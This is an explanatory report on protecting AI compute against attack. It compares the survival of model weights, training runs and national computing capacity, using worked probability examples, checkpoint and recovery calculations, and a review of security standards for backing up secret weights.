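# What has to survive an attack on AI compute: weights, training runs or national capacity

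## What an attack on AI compute can destroy

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. Most of the compute for advanced models is in large data centers, which are expensive, hard to hide and impossible to move. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the strikes as evidence that data centers are now targets in regional conflicts.

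An attack on AI compute can destroy a trained model, the progress and machines of a training run, or part of a country's total computing power for AI work. A backup file in another city can restore the trained model and help a training run recover, but it can't replace lost computing power. The protection needed therefore depends on which loss a state or developer is planning for.

### From chip to campus

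AI models run on chips that perform many calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a standard AI cabinet as holding four servers with 32 GPUs in total. These cabinets draw 30 to 250 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts. Older data centers cannot run this equipment without rebuilding, which limits where a developer could move after losing a site.

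A fast internal network joins the cabinets into a cluster, a group of chips that can work on one job. A data center may be one building or a campus of many. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb.

All of this depends on local supplies of power and water and on data lines to the outside. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, note that data centers usually keep backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies for blackouts. Ordinary processors and storage stand beside the GPUs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites with millions of processor cores and exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The storage holds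 software, training data and the models. Data centers also need skilled staff, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how nations compete over AI, lists them as an input alongside chips, electricity, water and data. A country can train more staff, but only with a delay and at high cost.

### What the stored files contain

A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, consists of simple, connected calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. Training determines these numbers, and they are enough to run the model, given the right software and chips. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or do work.

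The training run is the continuous process that produces the weights. Its first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At each step of the run, the model processes a batch of examples and the software measures the error. The software then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, uses both the latest gradient and running averages from earlier steps.

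A developer cannot resume a training run exactly from the weights alone. The run needs its whole training state: the weights, the optimizer's values, the position in the training data and the settings. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state at one moment. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints more efficiently, warns that a run restarted without the optimizer's averages can show large spikes or noisy updates.

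*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the training state for a common setup where the chips calculate with 16-bit numbers and the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. The table applies that calculation to a model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights.

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights (enough for inference) | 2 | 2 TB |
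| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The settings and the position in the data add little to a checkpoint's size. During training the chips also hold the gradients, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts as another 2 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint taken between steps can leave them out because the next step computes new ones.

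Fourteen bytes per parameter is typical, but some developers use less. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing each of Adam's averages in 2 bytes or even 1, which would reduce the same training state to 10 or 8 TB. Other optimizers store different values. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V4 Pro model with one called Muon (vLLM, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Finished weights can also be stored in less space. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters, but its weights take up only 1.56 TB, as measured by AMD (2026), because most of them are 4-bit numbers.

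A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves 12.5 gigabytes each second. At that rate, copying the 2 TB of weights takes about 3 minutes and copying the 14 TB of training state takes about 19 minutes, if the link carries no other traffic and the storage at both ends can keep up.

### The scale of a campus

A campus takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the Indiana site where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026 and had 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. The city of San Diego draws roughly 800 megawatts on average. Builders began clearing the land in February 2024, 32 months before Epoch counted the eighteenth building as operational. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80 percent of its power figures fall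 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of that size don't matter when comparing a campus with a file that can cross a network in minutes.

The Indiana site has 818,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, meaning it can do the work of 818,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Newer chips each count as more than one H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put a campus in Memphis at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, based on about 440,000 newer Nvidia processors.

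### Why training needs a cluster and inference does not

One copy of a very large model can run on a single server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X for Kimi K3. The fit on the Nvidia server is tight, and the preceding generation of Nvidia chips needs at least 16 GPUs. Memory sets the limit, because all of the model's weights have to stay loaded. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of them for each word it processes, but that part changes from word to word. On the AMD server, the weights take up 191 of the 288 gibibytes on each GPU. A service with millions of users needs many such servers, but each handles its own requests, so losing one does not stop the others.

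Training the trillion-parameter model would take 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including gradients, or 16 TB in total, which requires at least 52 of those AMD chips. The amount of calculation is a far larger obstacle. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a training job that ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs. Eight GPUs working at the same rate per chip would need 300 years for the same job.

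So developers split the model and the data over many chips, which must exchange results at every training step, as *FailBench* (2026) explains. In synchronous training, the usual form, every GPU must be working at the same time, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta and others. One failed chip can therefore halt the rest. These exchanges also need very fast connections, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes data centers that each run one coherent cluster, using a design that can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network.

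After an attack, a thousand surviving servers scattered across different places could still answer requests, but they could not easily take over a large training run. This difference is shrinking. Microsoft is linking its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on one job, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that decentralized training has made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. A large site may also be running many separate jobs, rather than one giant training run, when it is destroyed.

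### Destroyed, cut off or corrupted

Physical destruction of a site means the loss of its chips, buildings and any files stored only there, and it may kill or scatter the staff. The site is then useful only as a place to rebuild.

Loss of power or network connections leaves the equipment intact. When power fails, the chips' working memory is erased, and a training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint in durable storage. The same cluster can resume from that checkpoint once power returns. A site with power but no outside data lines can keep computing on the data it holds, but users elsewhere cannot reach it. For national capacity, the length of an outage matters more than its cause, since a campus without electricity for six months contributes as little during that time as a destroyed one.

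Covert corruption changes files or calculations while everything appears to work. It can be accidental, as when hardware produces wrong results without raising an error. *FailBench* lists this silent data corruption among the failures that operators of large clusters have documented. Corruption can also be deliberate. Help Net Security cites research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to corrupt a language model during training, however large the data set was. Clancy and Naugle leave poisoning out of their model for now, which is sensible because poisoning harms an AI model's quality and they measure quantities of compute.

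Copies are a poor defense against corruption, because copying a corrupted file also copies the corruption. The owner needs a version from before the change and some way to recognize it. If a thief copies the weights, the owner still has the original file, and the harm comes from what the thief can do with the copy.

### Protection and recovery

Hardening means making a site harder to damage, for example by burying, reinforcing or defending it. Brookings lists underground construction, anti-drone jamming and air defense among the options, but cautions that they are expensive and may not protect against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones or against power disruptions.

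Dispersal means spreading copies, work or machines over separate sites so that one attack cannot reach them all. Its weak point is common-cause loss, in which one event destroys several supposedly independent copies or sites. The storage system that Han and colleagues built for training clusters is a small-scale example. It keeps recent changes to the training state in the memory of two neighboring servers in the same rack, so a rack-wide power failure erases both copies and only the older one in remote storage survives. Han and colleagues accept this because rack failures are rare and the nearby copy is fast. Someone planning for an attack cannot rely on that rarity, because an attacker may deliberately cause an event that equipment failures seldom produce.

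Rebuild covers the repair or replacement of what an attack destroyed, including chips, buildings and power supply.

Two measures describe how well recovery works. The recovery point is the age of the newest usable copy when the loss occurs, which is also how much work is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes after the loss to resume work at a stated level. A developer who sends a checkpoint to another city every six hours has a recovery point of little more than six hours at worst. But if nobody notices a corruption for three weeks, the recovery point is three weeks, even if newer files exist. In both cases, the recovery time depends mostly on whether another cluster is free.

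### Three goals and their tests

The least demanding goal is that the weights survive. An owner meets it if at least one complete, uncorrupted copy exists after the attack and can run on hardware the owner can still reach. The weights file alone may not be enough. To run Kimi K3, vLLM needed new memory management and a dedicated program that puts requests into the form the model expects. At release, only complete software packages worked, because the parts depended on one another in complicated ways. Someone who archives weights should therefore archive the software with them and test that the archived copy runs. They could follow AMD's check on Kimi K3, in which engineers loaded the weights on eight GPUs and gave the model 1,319 mathematics problems.

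A developer may instead want the training run to survive, meaning that it finishes within a stated delay, say 30 days after its original date. Suppose an attack destroys a cluster when 30 days of work remain. The newest checkpoint elsewhere is 12 hours old, the developer needs 10 days to secure another cluster, and that cluster trains at half the speed. The remaining 30.5 days of work now take 61, and the run ends 41 days late. The old checkpoint accounts for one of those days, the search for machines for 10 and the slower cluster for 30, so more frequent checkpoints would save at most one day. Repeated failures on the replacement cluster would lengthen the delay further by reducing goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps.

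The third goal concerns national capacity, the total computing power a country can use for training and inference across all its sites. Clancy and Naugle measure it in zettaFLOPS, units of a billion trillion calculations per second. A country meets this goal if a stated share of its earlier capacity is working by a stated date, for example 80 percent within six months. In late November 2026, the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the largest held about 8 percent of it. A country with its capacity spread this way could lose its largest site and still meet the 80 percent target immediately, even if that site held the only copy of a model. If it lost nearly all its data centers, it could miss the target even with every model safe in an archive.

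That test counts only working chips, so chips that survive without electricity, cooling or staff add nothing to the total. Clancy and Naugle make the same point about growth, arguing that a nation with many chips stops gaining when power or water runs short.

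## Calculations of what survives

A worked example can show how much each form of protection helps with each of the three goals. Its illustrative numbers keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate any real attack.

A country has ten AI sites of equal size. One developer uses four of them for a training run that should last 100 days. The other six handle everything else, including inference and research experiments. The developer also has a finished model and stores three copies of that model's weights away from the ten sites. On day 60 of the run, an attack destroys five sites, including two used for the run. It also threatens each of the stored copies.

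### Copies of the weights

If the attack destroys each copy independently with probability p, the chance of losing all n copies is p^n. For three copies and p = 0.3, that is 2.7 percent.

Copies usually have something in common, such as a region or an administrator. Let c be the probability that one event destroys every copy at once. If that event doesn't happen, the attack may still destroy the copies one by one, so:

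chance of losing every copy = c + (1 − c) × p^n

With c = 0.05, the result for three copies is 7.6 percent, almost three times as high. The c term works like the simplest common-cause model in reliability engineering, which PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model* describes. In that model, every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. A real event may spare one of the three copies, so c should cover only events that leave no copies.

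More copies also increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. If a thief obtains each copy with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft among n copies is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Copies | Loss, no common cause | Loss, c = 0.05 | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
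| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.6% |

Making more copies cannot reduce the risk of loss below c. An owner with three copies would gain slightly more by halving c, which brings the risk to 5.1 percent, than by making a fourth copy.

The fourth copy lowers the chance of loss by 1.8 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 1.9. But the loss figures apply only if the attack happens, while thieves can try at any time. If the attack has a 10 percent chance of happening over the same period, even the second copy lowers the overall chance of loss by only about 2 points and raises the chance of theft by about as much. A third copy is then justified only by other dangers, such as fire or accidental deletion, or by a judgment that losing the model is worse than having a rival get it.

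Making the copies independent also lowers the risk of losing them all but raises the risk of theft. If three copies sit behind the same defenses, a thief might be able to steal either all of them or none, and the chance of a theft would then stay near 2 percent. Giving each copy its own staff and software removes a shared cause of loss, but it also gives thieves three separate organizations to try.

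Ordinary equipment failures show how misleading it can be to assume that failures are independent. Ford, Labelle and colleagues, in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010), studied a year of failures in tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. About 37 percent of machine failures came in bursts, each failure less than two minutes after the last. Allowing for correlated failures, they calculated that data with three copies in one cluster would go an average of 6.8 million days before no copy was available. Assuming independent failures gave 1.35 billion days, about 200 times as long. Adding a fourth copy multiplied the first estimate by 20 and the second by 2,000. Most of the failures were temporary, so these estimates concern access to data more than permanent loss.

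Separate data centers help a great deal against such failures. In the same calculations, two copies in each of two data centers stayed available 77 times as long as four copies in one. But Ford and colleagues assumed that data centers fail independently. *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013) also calls this assumption reasonable when each copy has its own data center, though it advises skepticism about extremely small probabilities based on it. The assumption is less suited to war than to disk faults. According to Brookings, the Iranian strikes damaged all three Amazon facilities on the same day.

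Copies kept in different places can still fail from the same cause. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2005) describes a New York data center that was destroyed in the attack of September 11, 2001. A backup site across the river took over as intended, but staff couldn't get to it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually could not keep running unattended. Baker and colleagues also warn that one administrator can erase every copy by mistake, and that losing a shared encryption key makes every copy useless. Shared operators are common in AI, since five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

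Even copies with nothing in common are not independent if their owner is unsure how strong the attacker is. Suppose p is 0.1 against a weak attacker and 0.5 against a strong one, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of losing all three copies, leaving out any common cause, rises from 2.7 percent to 6.3 percent, the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³. Nearly all of that 6.3 percent comes from the strong attacker, so an owner should choose the number of copies with the strong attacker in mind.

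Some copies may be unusable before the attack begins. Baker and colleagues calculate that two disks holding the same data have a 79 percent chance of losing it within 50 years if nobody checks them for silent errors. Checking three times a year cuts that to 0.8 percent if failures are independent, or 7.8 percent if one failure makes the next come ten times sooner. In the example with three copies of the weights, a 10 percent chance that any given copy is already bad raises p from 0.3 to 0.37 and the chance of total loss from 7.6 to 9.8 percent. Regularly loading the copies to test them could remove most of that increase.

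### The training run

The full run takes four sites for 100 days, or 400 site-days of work. By day 60, 240 site-days are complete and 160 remain. The table shows how long the run would take to finish after the attack, depending on whether a recent checkpoint exists elsewhere and whether the developer can take over two more sites.

| | Two other sites join | Only the two surviving sites |
|---|---|---|
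| Recent checkpoint elsewhere | 40 days (ends on day 100, on time) | 80 days (ends on day 140) |
| No usable checkpoint | 100 days (ends on day 160) | 200 days (ends on day 260) |

A checkpoint becomes more valuable as a training run goes on, while a claim on replacement sites is worth most early. If the developer can get replacement sites, a checkpoint saves as many days as the run has already lasted. If the developer has a checkpoint, replacement sites save as many days as the run had left, because half the machines would take twice as long to finish it. In a 100-day run, an attack on day 10 would make the sites worth 90 days and the checkpoint 10, and an attack on day 90 would reverse those figures. Checkpoints are cheap enough to keep throughout the run.

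The attack leaves three of the six sites that did other work. If two of them join the training run, the country finishes its new model on time but has one site left for everything else, including running the model.

Machines exist to replace those lost in an attack. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. But few of the remaining chips were idle, and by May 2026, when Epoch AI published the estimate, the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year. A developer without a prior agreement would have to outbid the current users, and other victims of the same attack might be bidding too. Developers can also rent whole sites from each other. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents,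 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

New chips in the delivery pipeline could also help. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million of those were running and 4 million were still being delivered or installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But new chips need a finished building with power, and an attack may have destroyed the one they were meant for.

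A large developer could instead use machines from its other work. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Pausing experiments could therefore save a training run without cutting off users, though it would delay the models those experiments were for.

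In the ten-site example, all chips are interchangeable, but engineers would actually have to adapt and test a run's software before moving it to another family of chips. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60 percent of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose the software work takes 20 days, during which the two surviving sites do 40 site-days of work. If the new sites then run at half speed, the remaining 120 site-days take another 40 days. The run ends on day 120, compared with day 100 if the chips are identical and day 140 if there are no extra sites.

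All these figures also depend on methods for training across sites, since the run must keep its speed per machine when its sites change.

### National capacity

The attack destroys half of the country's stock of working AI compute. Call the stock just before the attack 1, and suppose it was due to double every year. The plan was then to have 2^t after t years. If none of the later additions change and nobody replaces the destroyed chips, the country has:

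stock after the attack = 2^t − 0.5

The lag is the time since the country would have reached its current stock under the original plan. Right after the attack it has 0.5, which was its stock a year earlier, so it is 12 months behind. After one year it has 1.5 instead of 2, and it would have reached 1.5 about five months earlier under the plan. After two years it has 3.5 instead of 4 and is about two months behind. The lag in years, t years after the attack, is t − log₂(2^t − 0.5).

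The lag shrinks because the attack removes a fixed amount while the planned stock keeps growing. The missing 0.5 is half of the planned stock at first, a quarter after one year and an eighth after two. The lag is the time growth needs to make up that share, so it falls by about half each year. A published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute depends on the same mechanism.

This country passes the test of restoring 80 percent of its earlier capacity within six months, reaching that level after four and a half months and its full earlier stock after seven. But over the first year, the missing half-unit comes to 35 percent of the computing it had planned. The five-month lag at the end of that year doesn't show this loss, and the country can't go back and run the lost experiments on time.

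Actual growth has been faster than doubling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. These are world figures, and one country may grow faster or slower. The next table repeats the calculation for three growth rates.

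| Yearly growth of the stock | Lag at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 25 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2.6 times | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |

If the AI boom slowed to 40 percent growth a year, the same attack would still leave the country almost a year behind two years later. The claim that a single strike causes only a short delay therefore depends partly on the boom continuing.

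It also depends on construction continuing through the attack. If no new compute arrives for a year, the country ends that year with 0.5 instead of the planned 2. It last had 0.5 a year before the attack, so it is now 24 months behind. Because its stock was due to double each year, the missing additions equal the entire stock before the strike, or twice the capacity the strike destroyed.

The lag then depends on why the additions stopped. If the following year's chips arrive on their original dates, the lag falls to 8 months by the end of the second year. If the whole construction program instead restarts a year late, the lag is still 17 months at that point and never falls below 12. Stopping construction for a year can therefore cause a permanent delay, which destroying half the stock cannot do on its own.

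A partial halt in additions is plausible because developers add buildings to existing campuses over several years, so destroying a campus may also remove the site planned for next year's chips. If the country loses half of its first-year additions this way, it ends the year with a stock of 1 and is still 12 months behind. Replacement sites take time to build, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

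Assuming ten equal sites probably exaggerates how concentrated compute is in a large country. In September 2026, the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked had an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half was elsewhere. Losing half of national capacity in one attack is much more realistic for a small country with two or three sites.

Investors may change their plans after an attack. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances in peacetime and found that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. An attack that delayed grid connections or equipment could therefore make some projects unprofitable without damaging the sites themselves. Owners might also fear a second attack. But a government that saw AI as vital to the war could pay for construction itself and speed it up.

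### Changing one protection at a time

The first row of the next table assumes three copies of the weights, a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, no replacement sites for the run, and construction that continues as planned. Each later row changes one thing. The hardening row assumes that hardening saves one of the two training sites the attack would otherwise have destroyed.

| Case | Chance of losing the weights | Run ends | Capacity lag after one year |
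|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.6% | Day 140 | 5 months |
| A fourth copy of the weights | 5.8% | Day 140 | 5 months |
| No usable checkpoint | 7.6% | Day 260 | 5 months |
| Two other sites join the run | 7.6% | Day 100 | 5 months |
| Hardening saves one training site | 7.6% | Day 113 | 4 months |
| No new compute for a year | 7.6% | Day 140 | 24 months |

Hardening is the only protection here that improves both the run and national capacity, but neither gain is large. The run does better if the developer has a claim on two surviving sites. For national capacity, the hardened site preserves a tenth of the original stock of compute, but the country was due to add ten times the site's compute over the following year. If the hardening program reduced those additions by more than a tenth, the country would end the year with less compute than if it had hardened nothing.

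## Security design studies on backing up secret weights

In the ten-site example, a thief could steal the model by reaching any stored copy of the weights, so every extra copy raised the risk of theft. Encryption reduces that added risk because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But the owner then has to protect the key too, since losing it is as bad as losing every copy.

Most security guidance for weights focuses on theft and recommends keeping few copies. The American research organization RAND (2024) defined five security levels for AI developers, from SL1, which can stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL3 upward, a developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. No more than 20 people can make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new one. The study does not cover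 a model's integrity (whether anyone has altered it) or availability (whether its owner can still use it).

These rules allow a backup, since the executive could approve three archive copies in advance. But a developer could follow every rule and still keep all the copies in one city. Scality (2026), which sells storage, advises nearly the opposite, recommending copies in different regions and a store of earlier versions. Its advice addresses failed equipment and bad updates more than spies.

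Copies outside the owner's control are a particular risk. A breach at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, exposed incomplete weights belonging to some customers, according to Rackspace. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on laptops. An owner can't use a forgotten laptop copy as a backup, but a thief could still steal it.

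### Encrypted copies and split keys

An owner can encrypt the weights with a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long, and store the encrypted copy on drives with no network connection. A remote intruder can't read or erase that copy. Since a stolen drive is unreadable without the key, the owner can risk keeping more copies in more places. But a thief can keep the file for years and wait for a chance to steal the key.

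A single key holder might die, lose the key or sell it. To reduce this risk, the owner can split the key among n holders so that any k of them can restore it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose k is 2 and the key is the number 7. The owner picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. For k = 3 the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and remainder arithmetic. Each share is as big as the secret, so it makes sense to split the short key rather than the weights.

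The next table uses the same probabilities as the ten-site example. Each share has a 30 percent chance of being lost in the attack and a 2 percent chance of being stolen, and all these events are independent.

| Who can restore the key | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 30% | 2% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.008% |
| All 5 together | 83% | under 0.001% |
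| Any 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Splitting the key can reduce both risks. They are lower when any two of five holders can reconstruct the key than when one holder has all of it, and lower still with any three of nine. But nine holders are harder to vet than five, and the figures are too optimistic if the holders share an employer or a building.

Recovering the model requires at least one surviving encrypted file and enough surviving shares of the key. With three encrypted copies, the chance of losing every file is 7.6 percent. If the key is split into five shares and any three can rebuild it, the chance of losing the model rises to 22.6 percent. With nine shares and the same threshold of three, it is only 8.0 percent. An owner who worries only about theft could set the threshold so high that the backup is unlikely to work.

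Different people should hold the encrypted files and the shares of the key. A storage company can guard encrypted drives and check them for decay without being able to read them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a task force that includes security staff from AI companies, calls for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on protected models and keys. When the operation involves weights, at least one of them must belong to the most heavily vetted group. If exactly two people hold the key and both are needed, losing either one means losing the key, which has a 51 percent chance of happening in this example.

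The same draft tends to concentrate the most trusted people at the data center. Only they may enter the protected zones unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. One attack could therefore kill the key holders and destroy the files. People who work elsewhere should hold at least k shares.

### How a lost key destroys a surviving model

If fewer than k shares survive, the encrypted files are unusable, because trying every 256-bit key at a billion billion guesses per second would take more than 10^51 years.

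Some protections against theft make this kind of loss more likely. At SL4, RAND recommends creating the key that encrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that the machine's operator cannot read, and storing it nowhere else. Destroying those chips destroys the key, so a copy of the encrypted weights in another city is useless. At SL5, RAND adds an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any system for retrieving keys. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, so damage from an attack could conceivably trigger the erasure.

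These protections make sense for machines in daily use, because a thief could also use any method of recovering a key. The owner can keep the protections on those machines and make a separate archive copy of the weights, encrypted with a different key that is split into shares stored far apart. The archive key adds some risk of theft, and a strict policy against recoverable keys might forbid it. The owner would then have to decide whether losing the model is worse than having it stolen.

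### Limits on outbound data

A thief who gets past the other defenses still has to move a large file. For SL4, RAND therefore recommends using hardware to limit a protected site's total yearly output to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. For the 2 TB of weights in the earlier example, that is 100 GB a year, so copying the whole file out would take 20 years.

A thief might settle for less than the whole file. RAND notes that a model can work fairly well with its weights cut to 4 bits each, and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of a trillion 4-bit weights is 125 GB, which a thief could copy out in 15 months. RAND advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. That lowers the limit to 10 GB a year, so copying 125 GB would take more than 12 years. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits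 extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely hamper legitimate work.

The limit also rules out backup over the network. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of machines with access to the weights inside a single facility, with no direct network link to other such groups. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says the terabyte size of weights helps defenders by making covert theft harder. An authorized courier would have much less trouble with the size, because one portable drive can hold 2 TB.

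A finished model needs only one delivery per version, but a training run needs deliveries throughout. If a courier leaves once a day with the latest 14 TB checkpoint and the trip takes eight hours, the newest copy at the other site can be up to 32 hours old. Losing 32 hours of a 100-day run is tolerable. The rule is a much bigger problem for a run that uses several sites at once, because the sites have to exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such training may be infeasible under their rule, and they leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax it.

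Security restrictions may also make it harder to restore a model. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, that some high-security sites could restrict incoming as well as outgoing data. An owner should check that the replacement site can accept a drive or can lift the restriction in an emergency.

### Secure inference data centers

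In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running finished models and argues that developers could build one today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components behave as specified. Because such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

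The design protects the confidentiality and integrity of weights, algorithms and inference data against theft, manipulation and misuse by the most advanced states. RAND's summary of it does not mention physical destruction or backup. A missile that destroyed the building would breach neither confidentiality nor integrity, because nobody would have read or altered the weights. An owner who relies on such a facility for emergencies therefore needs a second one, or an archived copy of the model and somewhere to run it. Because the software is fixed, the two sites can be identical, which should make the second easier to prepare. Neither site would help a training run, since the design is for inference.

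The draft SL5 standard names availability as a goal, alongside confidentiality and integrity. Its requirements fall into ten groups from NIST's catalog of security controls, but omit contingency planning, the group that covers backup and recovery. Thiergart and colleagues limited this first version to measures that take years to prepare, and the complete standard will build on US government baselines that cover contingency planning. Those baselines were not written for secret files of several terabytes, so the complete standard will need to reconcile backup with its limits on copying. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) also lists system availability among the trade-offs in protecting an AI data center from a hostile state.

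Pattern Labs and Anthropic have also described how to protect weights while a model is running, by using trusted execution environments. According to Irregular's summary of their paper, the chips can prove cryptographically which software they are running, so the owner can confirm that the software will not copy the weights out. This addresses theft but does not show that a backup plan would work. For that, a developer could publish how many key holders a restoration requires, when staff last restored the model from the archive and how long that took, without revealing where the backups or keys are kept.

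### What to store with the weights

An owner needs more than weights and a key to get a model running again.

| Item | Purpose | Consequence of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces the model processes, and back | The output is gibberish |
| Configuration | Records the model's structure and number formats | Software cannot arrange the weights correctly |
| Serving code | Loads the weights and handles requests | Engineers have to rewrite it |
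| Drivers and libraries | Let the serving code use a particular chip | The code does not run |
| Code-signing keys | Authorize software on secured chips | The chips reject new or modified code |
| Compatible chips | Hold the weights and do the calculations | The model stays in storage |
| Experienced staff | Install, test and repair the system | Recovery takes much longer |

RAND counted only computing power for inference and the model's architecture as things a thief would need besides the weights. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights' structure. That list is realistic for a skilled thief with months to work, but an owner recovering from an attack may have only days. The software that runs the model is small compared with the weights, so archiving all of it takes little extra storage. Guo and Tomlinson describe several layers of this software, including chip-specific systems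 such as Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm, general libraries such as PyTorch, and programs that assign work to machines. An archive with versions for two chip families gives the owner more places to restart.

Code-signing keys are easy to overlook, but they need the same kind of split backup as the encryption key. The chips that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5 run only cryptographically signed code. Archived code with a valid signature would still work after an attack, but engineers moving the model to a different cluster would probably have to change the code and sign it again.

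Chips are harder to keep in reserve than weights because they are expensive and soon go out of date. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls spare computing power necessary for continuity but finds that demand exceeds supply. However, a single server can run even a very large model, so a contract for a few servers in another region would be enough to restart it.

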